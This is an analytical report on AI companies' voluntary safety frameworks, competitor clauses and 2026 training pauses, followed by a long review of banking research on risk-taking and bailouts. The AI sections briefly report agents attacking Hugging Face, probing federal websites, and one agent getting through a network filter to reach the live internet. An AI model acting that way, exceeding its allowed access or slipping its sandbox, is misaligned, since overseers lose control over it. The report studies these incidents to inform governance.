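Academic studies provide part of the evidence on deployers' safeguards. Staufer and colleagues documented products, which shows what controls a deployer could use but not which ones it switched on. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners how they had built their agents, which is more concrete than asking whether governance is mature, but a single survey cannot follow a firm over time. A better dataset would record the same deployers' safeguards, AI use and accidents for several years, with an outsider checking the entries. Such records for banks show differences in risk-taking that last for years.

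### When a rival's weakness becomes an excuse

Voluntary frameworks could narrow the gap if careful companies set an example and the others followed. In most frameworks, the company promises to add stricter safeguards before going further if a model passes a certain threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Anthropic (2026) credits its 2023 framework, the first of its kind, with some success. To comply with it, the company built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and in May 2025 it put stricter protections into force. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later added similar classifiers. These safeguards are real, but Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and its rivals might have acted anyway.

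Thirteen organisations had published a voluntary framework by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might judge their own models' risks against those of competitors' models. A company that did so could relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

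The clauses differed a good deal. OpenAI's was explicit and set conditions for relaxing its safeguards. The company would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, publicly admit the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Meta built the comparison into its critical risk threshold, which a model reached only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording only implied that rivals' models might count.

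These clauses have become more common. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first frameworks and added one in 2025.

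The clauses have some logic, since a company that refuses to help a terrorist may protect nobody if another company's model already gives the same help. But as Williams and colleagues explain, this holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. A company that relaxes its safeguards must also establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker protections, often without access to the details of the rival's capabilities or protections. This is harder than judging its own model, which can itself be difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

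The argument that a company may relax its safeguards to match a rival's is weakest for accidents, because these increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each, and that accidents seriously harm one user in a million under strong safeguards and five in a million under weak ones. If one company has strong safeguards and the other has weak ones, 60 people are harmed. If the first company relaxes its safeguards to match the second, the number rises to 100, even though the first company could correctly claim that its model was no more dangerous than the one already on the market.

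Williams and colleagues warn that small steps can add up in the same way. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, an increase each may consider negligible, the risk ends up 63% higher. They also warn of a faster decline, in which one defector sets the standard for the whole industry. In both cases, the clauses would make safeguards more equal by weakening the strongest ones.

In its framework, Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. This could raise standards where better safeguards are inexpensive, but Anthropic does not promise to delay a model until it has caught up.

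### Why companies withdrew their promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version of its framework, took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The new version keeps the protections already in force but turns many of the stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

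Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a close competitor with weak safeguards is level with Anthropic, the situation in which race models predict some of the strongest pressure to cut corners on safety.

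Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that no single developer controls the total risk. If it stopped development alone, it argues, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for joint action. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, security against the most capable state hackers may need help from national security agencies.

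Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, since a footnote already let Anthropic lower its requirements if competitors did not meet similar ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also welcome the new risk reports, in which the company must explain every three to six months why it is going ahead.

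But Williams and Freund believe that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because releasing one in breach of a public pledge would have brought much more criticism. They also worry that other companies will copy this change without also adopting the reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety promises.

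Later revisions changed less. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though this does not oblige it to pause. Another update allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to ask for outside review of the risk reports.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and the reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

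If the companies mean what they say, their reasoning supports minimum safeguards, because a rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic itself thinks its recommendations would work best if outside bodies governed all the relevant developers. A critic could reply that the argument is also convenient for the companies, since they can endorse a rule that doesn't exist without changing what they do.

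### When OpenAI stopped anyway

A disclosure later in 2026 complicates the view that companies slow down only if their rivals do. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

The next month OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under a new OpenAI rule described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must stop the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule is much more specific than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

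A larger pause followed in September. An agent in training, meant to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI explained that it had argued the system was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

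OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards for behaving as intended. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because the company gave up a product before any customer had an accident with it.

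The pauses are somewhat weaker evidence. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) describes OpenAI as under pressure from lawmakers and experts hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The Hugging Face attack was already notorious. People could see these accidents and trace them to OpenAI, and reputation gives a firm a strong reason to act in such cases. The September pause also left ChatGPT and other public services running, so OpenAI kept most of its income.

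Anthropic did not treat OpenAI's August pause as an example to follow, arguing that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, however, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own incidents, 北京商报 reported. Both companies therefore showed restraint after accidents of their own, and each decided when to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed.

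### Companies that never made a promise

Voluntary frameworks do not bind four of the nine companies in the index, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have none. The reviewers gave some of them a little credit for signing general safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as generic. Companies without a framework can still be subject to rules. Three of the four are Chinese, and the institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation.

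Publishing a framework may change little. xAI has published one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published frameworks.

If a developer with no framework releases a capable, poorly protected model, careful developers with a competitor clause in their frameworks can have grounds to relax their own safeguards. Governments in several places have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks, which would at least reduce the number without one.

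These policies constrain most deployers even less. A developer's safeguards can protect its customers' users, as when Anthropic's classifiers block help with weapons in almost any product that runs on its models. But Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks, which do not include the theft of a rent payment. Even if the framework works as intended, Firm B's agent would still send money without asking anyone.

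## Why do some banks keep taking more risk than others?

Because bank records cover several crises, they can show whether firms become more careful after heavy losses, and they suggest that firms often do not.

### Two crises, nine years apart

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors who had lost money there sold other assets to raise cash, and prices fell around the world. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their market value within two months. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years, but a much worse one began in 2007.

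In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) used the crises of 1998 and 2007 to test two hypotheses. The learning hypothesis is that a bank that suffers badly in one crisis changes its business or reduces its risk appetite, and so does better in the next. The business model hypothesis is that a bank does badly because of the way it makes money. It keeps working that way, perhaps because changing would cost too much profit, and does badly again. If every crisis is unique, neither hypothesis holds, and losses in 1998 should not predict losses in 2007 at all.

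The researchers studied 347 US banks and similar firms with listed shares in both 1998 and 2006. They compared how far each firm's share price fell between early August 1998 and its lowest point that year with the return to its shareholders from July 2007 to December 2008. The average loss was 26% in the 1998 crisis and 31% a year in the later one.

Banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in the later crisis. Each percentage point that shareholders lost in 1998 went with an extra loss of 0.66 points a year in the crisis. After adjustment for size, recent returns and other differences, a bank whose 1998 result was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse lost 6.1 points a year more. One standard deviation more leverage (reliance on borrowed money) went with an extra loss of 7.0 points, so a bank's result from nine years earlier predicted its losses almost as well as its current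 leverage. Of the 347 firms, 7.5% had failed by the end of 2009, and a 1998 result one standard deviation worse went with a probability of failure 5 percentage points higher.

Most of this pattern comes from the worst performers. The fifth of banks that lost most in 1998 lost about 17 points a year more in the later crisis than the fifth that had lost least, while the groups in between did not differ reliably from the best. Even the poor performers only tended to do badly again. Fifty-one firms were in the bottom third both times, compared with about 39 expected by chance, but more than half of the firms in the bottom third in 1998 were out of it the second time.

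Stubborn chief executives could explain this pattern. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2008, and he said "We learned a ton in '98" a few months before the bank collapsed. But only 43% of the firms had kept their chief executive, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues could not detect any difference between these firms and the rest in how well performance in 1998 predicted performance in the later crisis.

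The 51 repeat poor performers had some things in common. Before both crises, they had about 30% more leverage than other firms. They also relied more on short-term borrowing, which is dangerous in a panic because lenders can refuse to renew it. In the three years before the 2007 crisis, their assets grew 70% faster. But these traits do not fully explain why the same firms did poorly twice. Adjusting for growth weakens the link between performance in the two crises by about a quarter, and adjusting for short-term borrowing leaves it unchanged.

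General bad management is an unlikely explanation too, because the banks' weakness appeared only under stress, and their losses in 1998 did not predict their returns in the calm period of 2005 and 2006. The risk may even have been worthwhile for shareholders, since the profits in good years may have outweighed the greater chance of failure.

The researchers say they cannot rule out that banks learned from 1998 and bought assets they believed were safe but that then collapsed, although the banks' heavy borrowing suggests they had not changed much. The effect appears only in the larger half of the banks in the sample. It shrinks by about a third if the later crisis period includes 2009, and it is less certain under a method that gives extreme cases less weight. The effect may arise because banks expect to be rescued, but it was no stronger at banks with more than $50 billion in assets, where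 that expectation should be greatest.

Individual bankers do seem to learn. Yu (2025), in *Do bank CEOs learn from crisis experiences?*, studied chief executives who had lived through the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when thousands of lenders failed or needed help. Yu traced where 426 of them had worked at the height of the crisis and measured their exposure by the rate of bank failures in those states. Banks run by the more exposed executives took less risk, and their shares returned 4.2 percentage points more in the worst months of the 2008 crisis. When a chief executive retired and a more exposed one took over, the bank became more cautious only after the change. A new chief executive can therefore change a bank's habits, but a crisis doesn't ensure that a bank will be run by someone who has learned from it.

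### Risk managers with rank and pay

Most large banks employ people whose job is to stop others from taking too much risk. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power these people had at 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1994 to 2009. Their Risk Management Index combines six facts about a company in a given year:

- whether it has a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole company
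- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average for all the companies

A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights so that a single score captures as much of the variation in the six measures as possible. The researchers therefore did not have to decide how much a seat among the top executives should count. They estimated some of the pay figures because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives.

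The study's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a high index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, a smaller proportion of bad loans, higher profits and better returns for shareholders. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk.

It is less clear what these companies had done differently. They appear to have held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionate amount held by the very largest banks.

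They also found signs that differences between banks persist. Companies with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than others of similar size over the next eleven years. The average risk management index rose after 1999, but the companies that had suffered most in 1998 did not catch up.

Cautious banks may choose strong risk managers, so a powerful risk officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. To rule out a lasting culture of caution as the explanation, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in different years. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk was about 13% lower the following year. For an average company, this means a fall of about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%.

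A company's attitude to risk can also change. After a scare, a board might cut risk and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and used only the part of each company's index that this could predict. The link with lower tail risk remained, and it also remained when they took account of each company's own tail risk in the previous two years. The first method assumes that changes at similar companies affected a company's later risk only through its own index. That is open to doubt, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face similar rules. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result.

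The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test of whether risk committees and chief risk officers reduce risk. It required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements. It also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees and officers do not explain the fall. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also reports no evidence of an effect.

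*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) suggests that requiring banks to have a risk committee might not work, because a board that trusts its risk figures may decide it can safely take more risk. The later journal version reports that banks that had set up a committee voluntarily were less risky, especially if its members had expertise, but banks that were legally required to set one up did not become less risky. We would expect this if banks set up committees because they are already cautious.

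*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold far more new and untested derivatives. It suggests that the officers encouraged this by aiming for the highest return for a given amount of risk, and that their presence made other managers feel free to take chances.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured something broader, so these findings don't refute theirs. By their definition, every company in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so the remaining differences came from rank, pay, expertise and the number of meetings. Requiring companies by law to have a chief risk officer is much easier than making their boards listen to that officer.

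### Why one rule can have opposite effects

Owners and managers often want different amounts of risk. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $8 million from its owners and $92 million from depositors. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $24 million. The bet loses $2 million on average, but the owners gain an average of $6 million because they either gain $20 million or lose only their $8 million. If the bet fails, the depositors or their insurer bear the other $16 million of the loss. A salaried manager with no shares gains little if the bet succeeds and may lose their job if it fails.

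A capital rule requires owners to put in more of their own money. With $24 million at stake, the owners in this example would bear the whole loss, so they would refuse the bet. But the rule also lowers their percentage return on ordinary banking. A profit of $1.6 million is a 20% return on $8 million, but less than 7% on $24 million. Owners who want to restore their old return may push for riskier loans, and they are more likely to succeed if one of them is powerful enough to overrule the managers.

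Laeven and Levine (2008), in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, tested this reasoning on nearly 300 large listed banks in 48 countries. They treated a bank as widely held if no shareholder had 10% of the votes. For the others, they calculated the largest owner's share of the profits. They measured safety with the z-score, which is the sum of a bank's average return on assets and its capital as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1% average return, 8% capital and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a z-score of 18, so its return would have to fall 18 standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

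Laeven and Levine found that banks with powerful owners were riskier. When the largest owner's share of the profits was 28 percentage points higher, the bank's z-score, a measure of its distance from insolvency, was about a third lower. The link was about half as strong when they compared only banks in the same country, and it disappeared in countries whose laws protect small shareholders best.

The effect of regulation also depended on who owned the bank. The table gives the change in risk, in standard deviations, that went with an increase of one standard deviation in each type of regulation:

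| Regulation | Widely held bank | Bank whose largest owner has a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Falls by 0.3 | Rises by 0.2 |
| Tighter limits on non-lending business | No significant change | Rises by 0.4 |
| Deposit insurance | No significant change | Rises by 0.4 |

On these figures, a stricter capital rule stops reducing risk when the largest owner's share reaches about 30%.

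The results fit the theory, but they come from comparing different banks rather than observing the effects of a rule change. Laeven and Levine recorded ownership in 2001 and risk mainly between 1996 and 2001, and they urge caution about whether ownership causes risk. They also did not try to establish the right amount of risk. A manager who wants to keep a job may take too little, refusing loans that would be good for everyone.

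### What carries over to AI deployers

Some AI deployers are banks, but none of these studies measured accidents with AI. Most other deployers also differ from banks in ways that affect the results.

People with insured deposits have little reason to leave a bank that takes more risk or to demand higher interest from it. Many deployers have no customers with this kind of protection, so the finding on deposit insurance does not apply to them directly. The closest equivalent is a deployer whose liability insurance premium does not depend on the precautions it takes.

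*Borrowed money.* The bet in the example appeals to the owners because most of the money at risk belongs to others. A software start-up funded by its shareholders may owe very little. But if it couldn't pay all the damages from a large accident, the victims would bear the rest of the loss, as the depositors do in the example. Powerful owners might then favour risk for a similar reason, but nobody has tested this. The results on capital rules depend even more on how banks finance themselves, and the 30% figure has no meaning for a payment company. The general warning is still relevant, because a deployer that has to pay for human approval of transfers might try to recover the cost by giving its agent riskier work elsewhere.

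Banks continued to differ in how much risk they took even under government supervision. Stulz and colleagues cite research showing that banks take less risk when supervisors watch them more closely, so unsupervised AI deployers might differ from one another even more. Supervision and disclosure rules also produced much of the data behind these studies, but many AI deployers publish nothing about the rank or pay of whoever is responsible for AI safety, and the risk from their systems is hard to measure.

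The persistent differences in risk-taking that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found depend only partly on features specific to banks. Many deployers have nothing close to banks' heavy leverage and short-term loans, but they do have rapid growth and a profitable way of working that managers don't want to give up. Deployers can replace their models and products within months, so there is little reason to expect their differences to last exactly as long as those of banks. But the bank shareholders in the study lost their own money in 1998, and many of their banks were still badly exposed nine years later. A deployer whose accidents mostly hurt people other than its owners has even less reason to change.

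The evidence on risk managers depends least on how a firm is financed, since any company may have some staff who earn more when an AI system does more and others who are supposed to hold it back. Insured deposits still matter, because a bank needs strong internal controls partly to make up for depositors who don't watch it. McKinsey found that organisations with an AI team with clear responsibility had more mature safeguards, but, as with the Risk Management Index, this may be because careful organisations are the ones that create such teams. Experience with Dodd-Frank suggests that Firm B could appoint a chief AI risk officer and still let its agent send money without approval.

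## Does the prospect of a bailout make banks take more risk?

A bailout spares a bank some of the cost of its own mistakes, which might help explain why some banks keep taking more risk than others. In theory, the effect could go either way, because a guarantee gives a bank one reason to take more risk and another to take less.

### Two effects of a guarantee

The prospect of a bailout gives banks a reason to take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. If the state will cover part of the losses, a bank's owners lose less when a bet fails. Lenders, like insured depositors, also have less reason to charge a risky bank more or move their money elsewhere.

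The spending model shows how strong this effect could be. By the formula for s, a firm that buys any safeguards leaves expected harm of 1/(k · λ) million dollars. A bailout that halves the internalised share λ therefore doubles the remaining harm. With the earlier numbers, if the firm's share falls from 10% to 5%, expected harm rises from $10 million to $20 million.

A guarantee also gives a bank a reason to take less risk, because it raises the bank's *charter value*, the value today of the profits the bank can expect if it stays in business. Lenders accept lower interest from a bank with a guarantee, so the bank earns more in every year it survives, and its owners lose those profits if it closes. Suppose the guarantee in the example also makes the firm's business worth $50 million more, and a serious accident would close the firm. The firm again has $100 million to lose, half in damages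 and half in future profits, so it spends $2.3 million, as it did without the guarantee. If the guarantee instead made the business worth $150 million more, the firm would spend $3 million and expected harm would fall to $5 million.

This second effect depends on the owners losing the bank when it fails. *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016) therefore distinguishes between rescuing a bank's lenders and rescuing its shareholders or managers. In the paper's model, rescuing the people who choose the risk always makes them less careful. Rescuing lenders can make the bank more or less careful, depending on whether the lenders would otherwise have adjusted their interest rate to the risk the bank takes.

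Suppose a bank borrows $100, and its lenders get nothing if it fails. Ignoring ordinary interest, lenders need $111 back from a bank with a 10% chance of failure and $125 from one with a 20% chance. If they can see how much risk the bank is taking, doubling the risk raises the repayment by $14, and a guarantee removes that penalty. If they can't see, they set the repayment in advance, so there is no penalty for the guarantee to remove. The guarantee then only reduces the repayment from $111 to $100, which makes success worth $11 more to the bank and gives it a reason to be careful.

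The paper's equations imply that a larger guarantee makes a bank safer only if the share of its debt that does not respond to its choices is greater than its probability of success. For a bank with a 95% chance of success, that share would have to exceed 95%. If the bank can also choose how much to borrow, a guarantee always leads it to borrow more and take more risk.

A promise to rescue banks only after certain events, such as a shock to the whole economy, may do better than a broader one. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999) shows that if a central bank commits to this in advance, the gain in the value of staying in business can outweigh the moral hazard.

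### Separating bad luck from bad behaviour

Researchers can't measure moral hazard by checking whether rescued banks took more risk. Banks that take more risk are more likely to need rescuing, so risk and rescues would be correlated even if bankers never considered a bailout. Large banks pose a similar problem. They may take risks because they expect help or for some other reason related to their size.

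*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) uses German regional politics as a factor that changed a bank's chance of rescue without otherwise changing its risk. An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), explains the method in detail and covers all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, 8% of them were in distress, meaning that the authorities thought they could not survive without support. About three quarters of the distressed banks received new capital, and the rest had to merge with healthier ones.

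The method uses two equations:

chance of rescue if in distress: π = Φ(a · X + b · Z)

chance of distress = Φ(g · π + c · X)

X stands for facts about the bank and the local economy, such as the bank's size and bad loans, and Z stands for political and institutional facts that should affect only rescues. Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Dam and Koetter estimated the first equation from the distressed banks and used it to calculate π, the expected chance of rescue, for every bank. They then tested whether g was positive, which would mean that banks with a higher π were more likely to get into distress.

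Rescues were less likely around state elections. They were more likely under a coalition of the two main parties than under a conservative government, and in states that had recently rescued a larger share of their troubled banks. The researchers also took account of each bank's banking association (one of 38) and the central bank branch that supervised it (one of nine).

In the published version, a rise of two standard deviations in the expected chance of rescue increased the probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In the earlier version, the expected chance of rescue rose from roughly 38% to 89%, and the probability of distress rose from 6.2% to 9.9%.

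This is a large effect, but much smaller than the spending model implies. If a rescue cost the owners nothing, their expected share of the loss would have fallen from 62% to 11%, and under the model the remaining harm would have grown nearly sixfold. The actual probability of distress grew by only about 60%. Charter value, supervision or managers' fear for their jobs may have limited the banks' risk-taking, or the relationship between care and risk may differ from the one in the model.

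The study has some limits as evidence on government bailouts. The new capital came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, and Dam and Koetter left out rescues by the state. The effect came mainly from small cooperative banks owned by their members. The researchers could not detect it among publicly incorporated banks, though they suspect there were too few of these to tell.

The method also assumes that politics affects risk only through rescues. If a government that favoured bailouts also pressed local banks to lend to struggling companies, the estimated effect of bailouts would include some of the distress caused by that lending. Political pressure should be strongest at savings banks, which local governments own, yet the effect was larger when the researchers left those banks out. The effect also appeared in four of five other measures of risk, including bad loans.

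### Warnings, fines and action against managers

German supervisors could intervene at a bank long before it failed. The working paper sorts what they did into four groups:

- warnings, such as reprimands, hearings and threats of further measures
- restrictions, such as bans on paying dividends or making new loans
- action against managers, such as rejecting an appointment, limiting a manager's powers or installing a supervisory officer
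- fines on the bank or its managers

Dam and Koetter tested whether the link between expected rescue and distress was weaker where supervisors had intervened. Warnings and restrictions made no detectable difference. Action against managers weakened the link enough to lower the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points on average. Fines lowered it by 0.45 points, though this effect was statistically uncertain for many banks. These two measures probably had an effect because a rescue saves the bank but doesn't restore a manager's authority or refund a fine.

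The ranking changes with the measure of risk. With measures other than distress, fines usually still worked, action against managers never did, and warnings appeared to help on two. Fines were rare, so their estimated effect is based on few cases. Warnings may have done more good than the study could detect, because a bank that took one seriously and improved would look like any other sound bank in the data.

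Together, the results favour fines over warnings, but they do not show how large a fine must be. They are relevant to minimum safeguards for AI because a regulator that found an agent moving money without approval could respond with a fine or a warning.

### When the savings banks lost their guarantee

In July 2001 German savings banks lost a state guarantee because the European Union made Germany abolish it, after private banks complained that it was an unfair subsidy. The decision was unrelated to any crisis. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) used the change to study how banks behave when they lose a guarantee. It compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee.

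The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers, and the other banks showed no similar change. An earlier version, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (2010), gives the size of the effects. It follows 87,702 business customers of the savings banks from 1996 to 2006 and rates each by a score that combines profits, sales, net worth and other items from its accounts. A higher score means a safer borrower. After adjustment for local conditions, the savings banks changed their lending as follows:

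| | Change after the guarantee ended |
|---|---|
| Average borrower's safety score | 7.5% higher |
| Average loan | 17.2% smaller |
| Interest margin over government bonds | 0.46 percentage points higher |

The savings banks' borrowers were safer even though Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made them less safe. The banks also charged these borrowers more, so they were not simply accepting lower returns for lower risk. The banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed most. This fits moral hazard, although banks at an extreme often move back towards the average anyway.

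The researchers had no data on individual borrowers at the other German banks, so they compared the two groups by the banks' own distance from insolvency, using a z-score like the one in Laeven and Levine's study. The typical savings bank's score rose by about two thirds, while the typical score in the other group fell by almost half. The two groups started far apart and ended nearly level. The score needs several years of data, so they could not check whether the groups had already been converging before 2001.

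Bond prices suggest that lenders began to watch savings banks more closely. In the 12 weeks after the announcement, the extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds averaged 0.51 percentage points, up from 0.45 in the 12 weeks before. The figure for other banks barely changed. The increase of 0.06 points is small, however, and Gropp and colleagues do not show that this pressure alone caused the change in lending.

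### The same reform, the opposite result

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (Körner and Schnabel, 2013) concludes that savings banks took *more* risk after the same reform. Savings banks part-own the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that also lost their guarantee and that raise much of their money from bond investors. The Landesbanken had to pay more to borrow, and the increase spread to savings banks through the public banking network. Higher costs reduced the savings banks' charter value, so they had less to lose if they failed.

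The Landesbanken themselves also became less careful. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, most of them shared among several banks. Before July 2001, Landesbanken lent to companies about as risky as other banks' borrowers. Afterwards their borrowers were riskier, yet the Landesbanken charged 0.27 to 0.66 percentage points less than other banks. The shift was greatest at the Landesbanken that expected the largest cuts in their credit ratings, and therefore the largest loss of future profits.

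The way the guarantee ended helps to explain this. Until July 2005 the Landesbanken could still issue guaranteed bonds if they matured by the end of 2015. The banks' prospects worsened in 2001, but their lenders had no reason to watch them more closely for another four years. The Landesbanken borrowed heavily during this time, and some of their new business was short-term funding for mortgage securities and similar assets. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they withdraw guarantees. They also note that the governments still owned the Landesbanken, so an implicit guarantee replaced the explicit one.

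None of this explains why the two studies of savings banks disagree. They may have made different comparisons. Savings banks as a group may have become safer than other German banks, while those tied to the hardest-hit Landesbanken became riskier than other savings banks. But that is hard to reconcile with Gropp and colleagues' finding that savings banks had safer borrowers where rating agencies had downgraded the regional Landesbank most.

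The studies also disagree about how much lenders mattered. Customer deposits supplied about 60% of the savings banks' funding, and these deposits remained insured. Most of the people who financed a savings bank therefore had no new reason to monitor it, which makes Körner and Schnabel's explanation plausible. Gropp and colleagues have strong evidence from the accounts of tens of thousands of borrowers, so their result deserves more weight than a simple correlation between bailouts and risk, but it is not settled.

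### Evidence from the United States

US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers with deposits above that limit rushed to withdraw them. Some banks had joined networks in which a bank splits a large deposit into pieces small enough to be fully insured, places them at other banks and takes similar pieces in return. Joining usually takes at least three to six months, so a bank outside the networks could not get this protection once the panic had started.

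*The Economics of Market-Based Deposit Insurance* (Kim, Kundu and Purnanandam, 2024) compares banks that did and did not join a reciprocal deposit network, which spreads large deposits across banks so that more of the money is insured. The banks that joined did so around 2018, when a rule change made these deposits cheaper to hold. Banks in both groups were similar and held money for public bodies such as school districts, a common reason for joining. After the 2023 banking crisis, insured deposits grew by 4.85% more at the banks that had joined, and these banks paid about 0.11 percentage points less interest. They also increased their holdings of long-dated securities by 4.84%, and the average maturity of their securities rose by 3.7%.

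Long-dated securities lose more value when interest rates rise, the kind of risk that had set off the crisis. The banks with more insurance therefore kept their customers and took more risk, as both sides of the theory suggest. The increase in risk was modest, and some of it may have been reasonable, because a bank whose depositors are unlikely to withdraw their money can more safely hold long-term investments. Kim and colleagues measured the banks' exposure but not any resulting losses.

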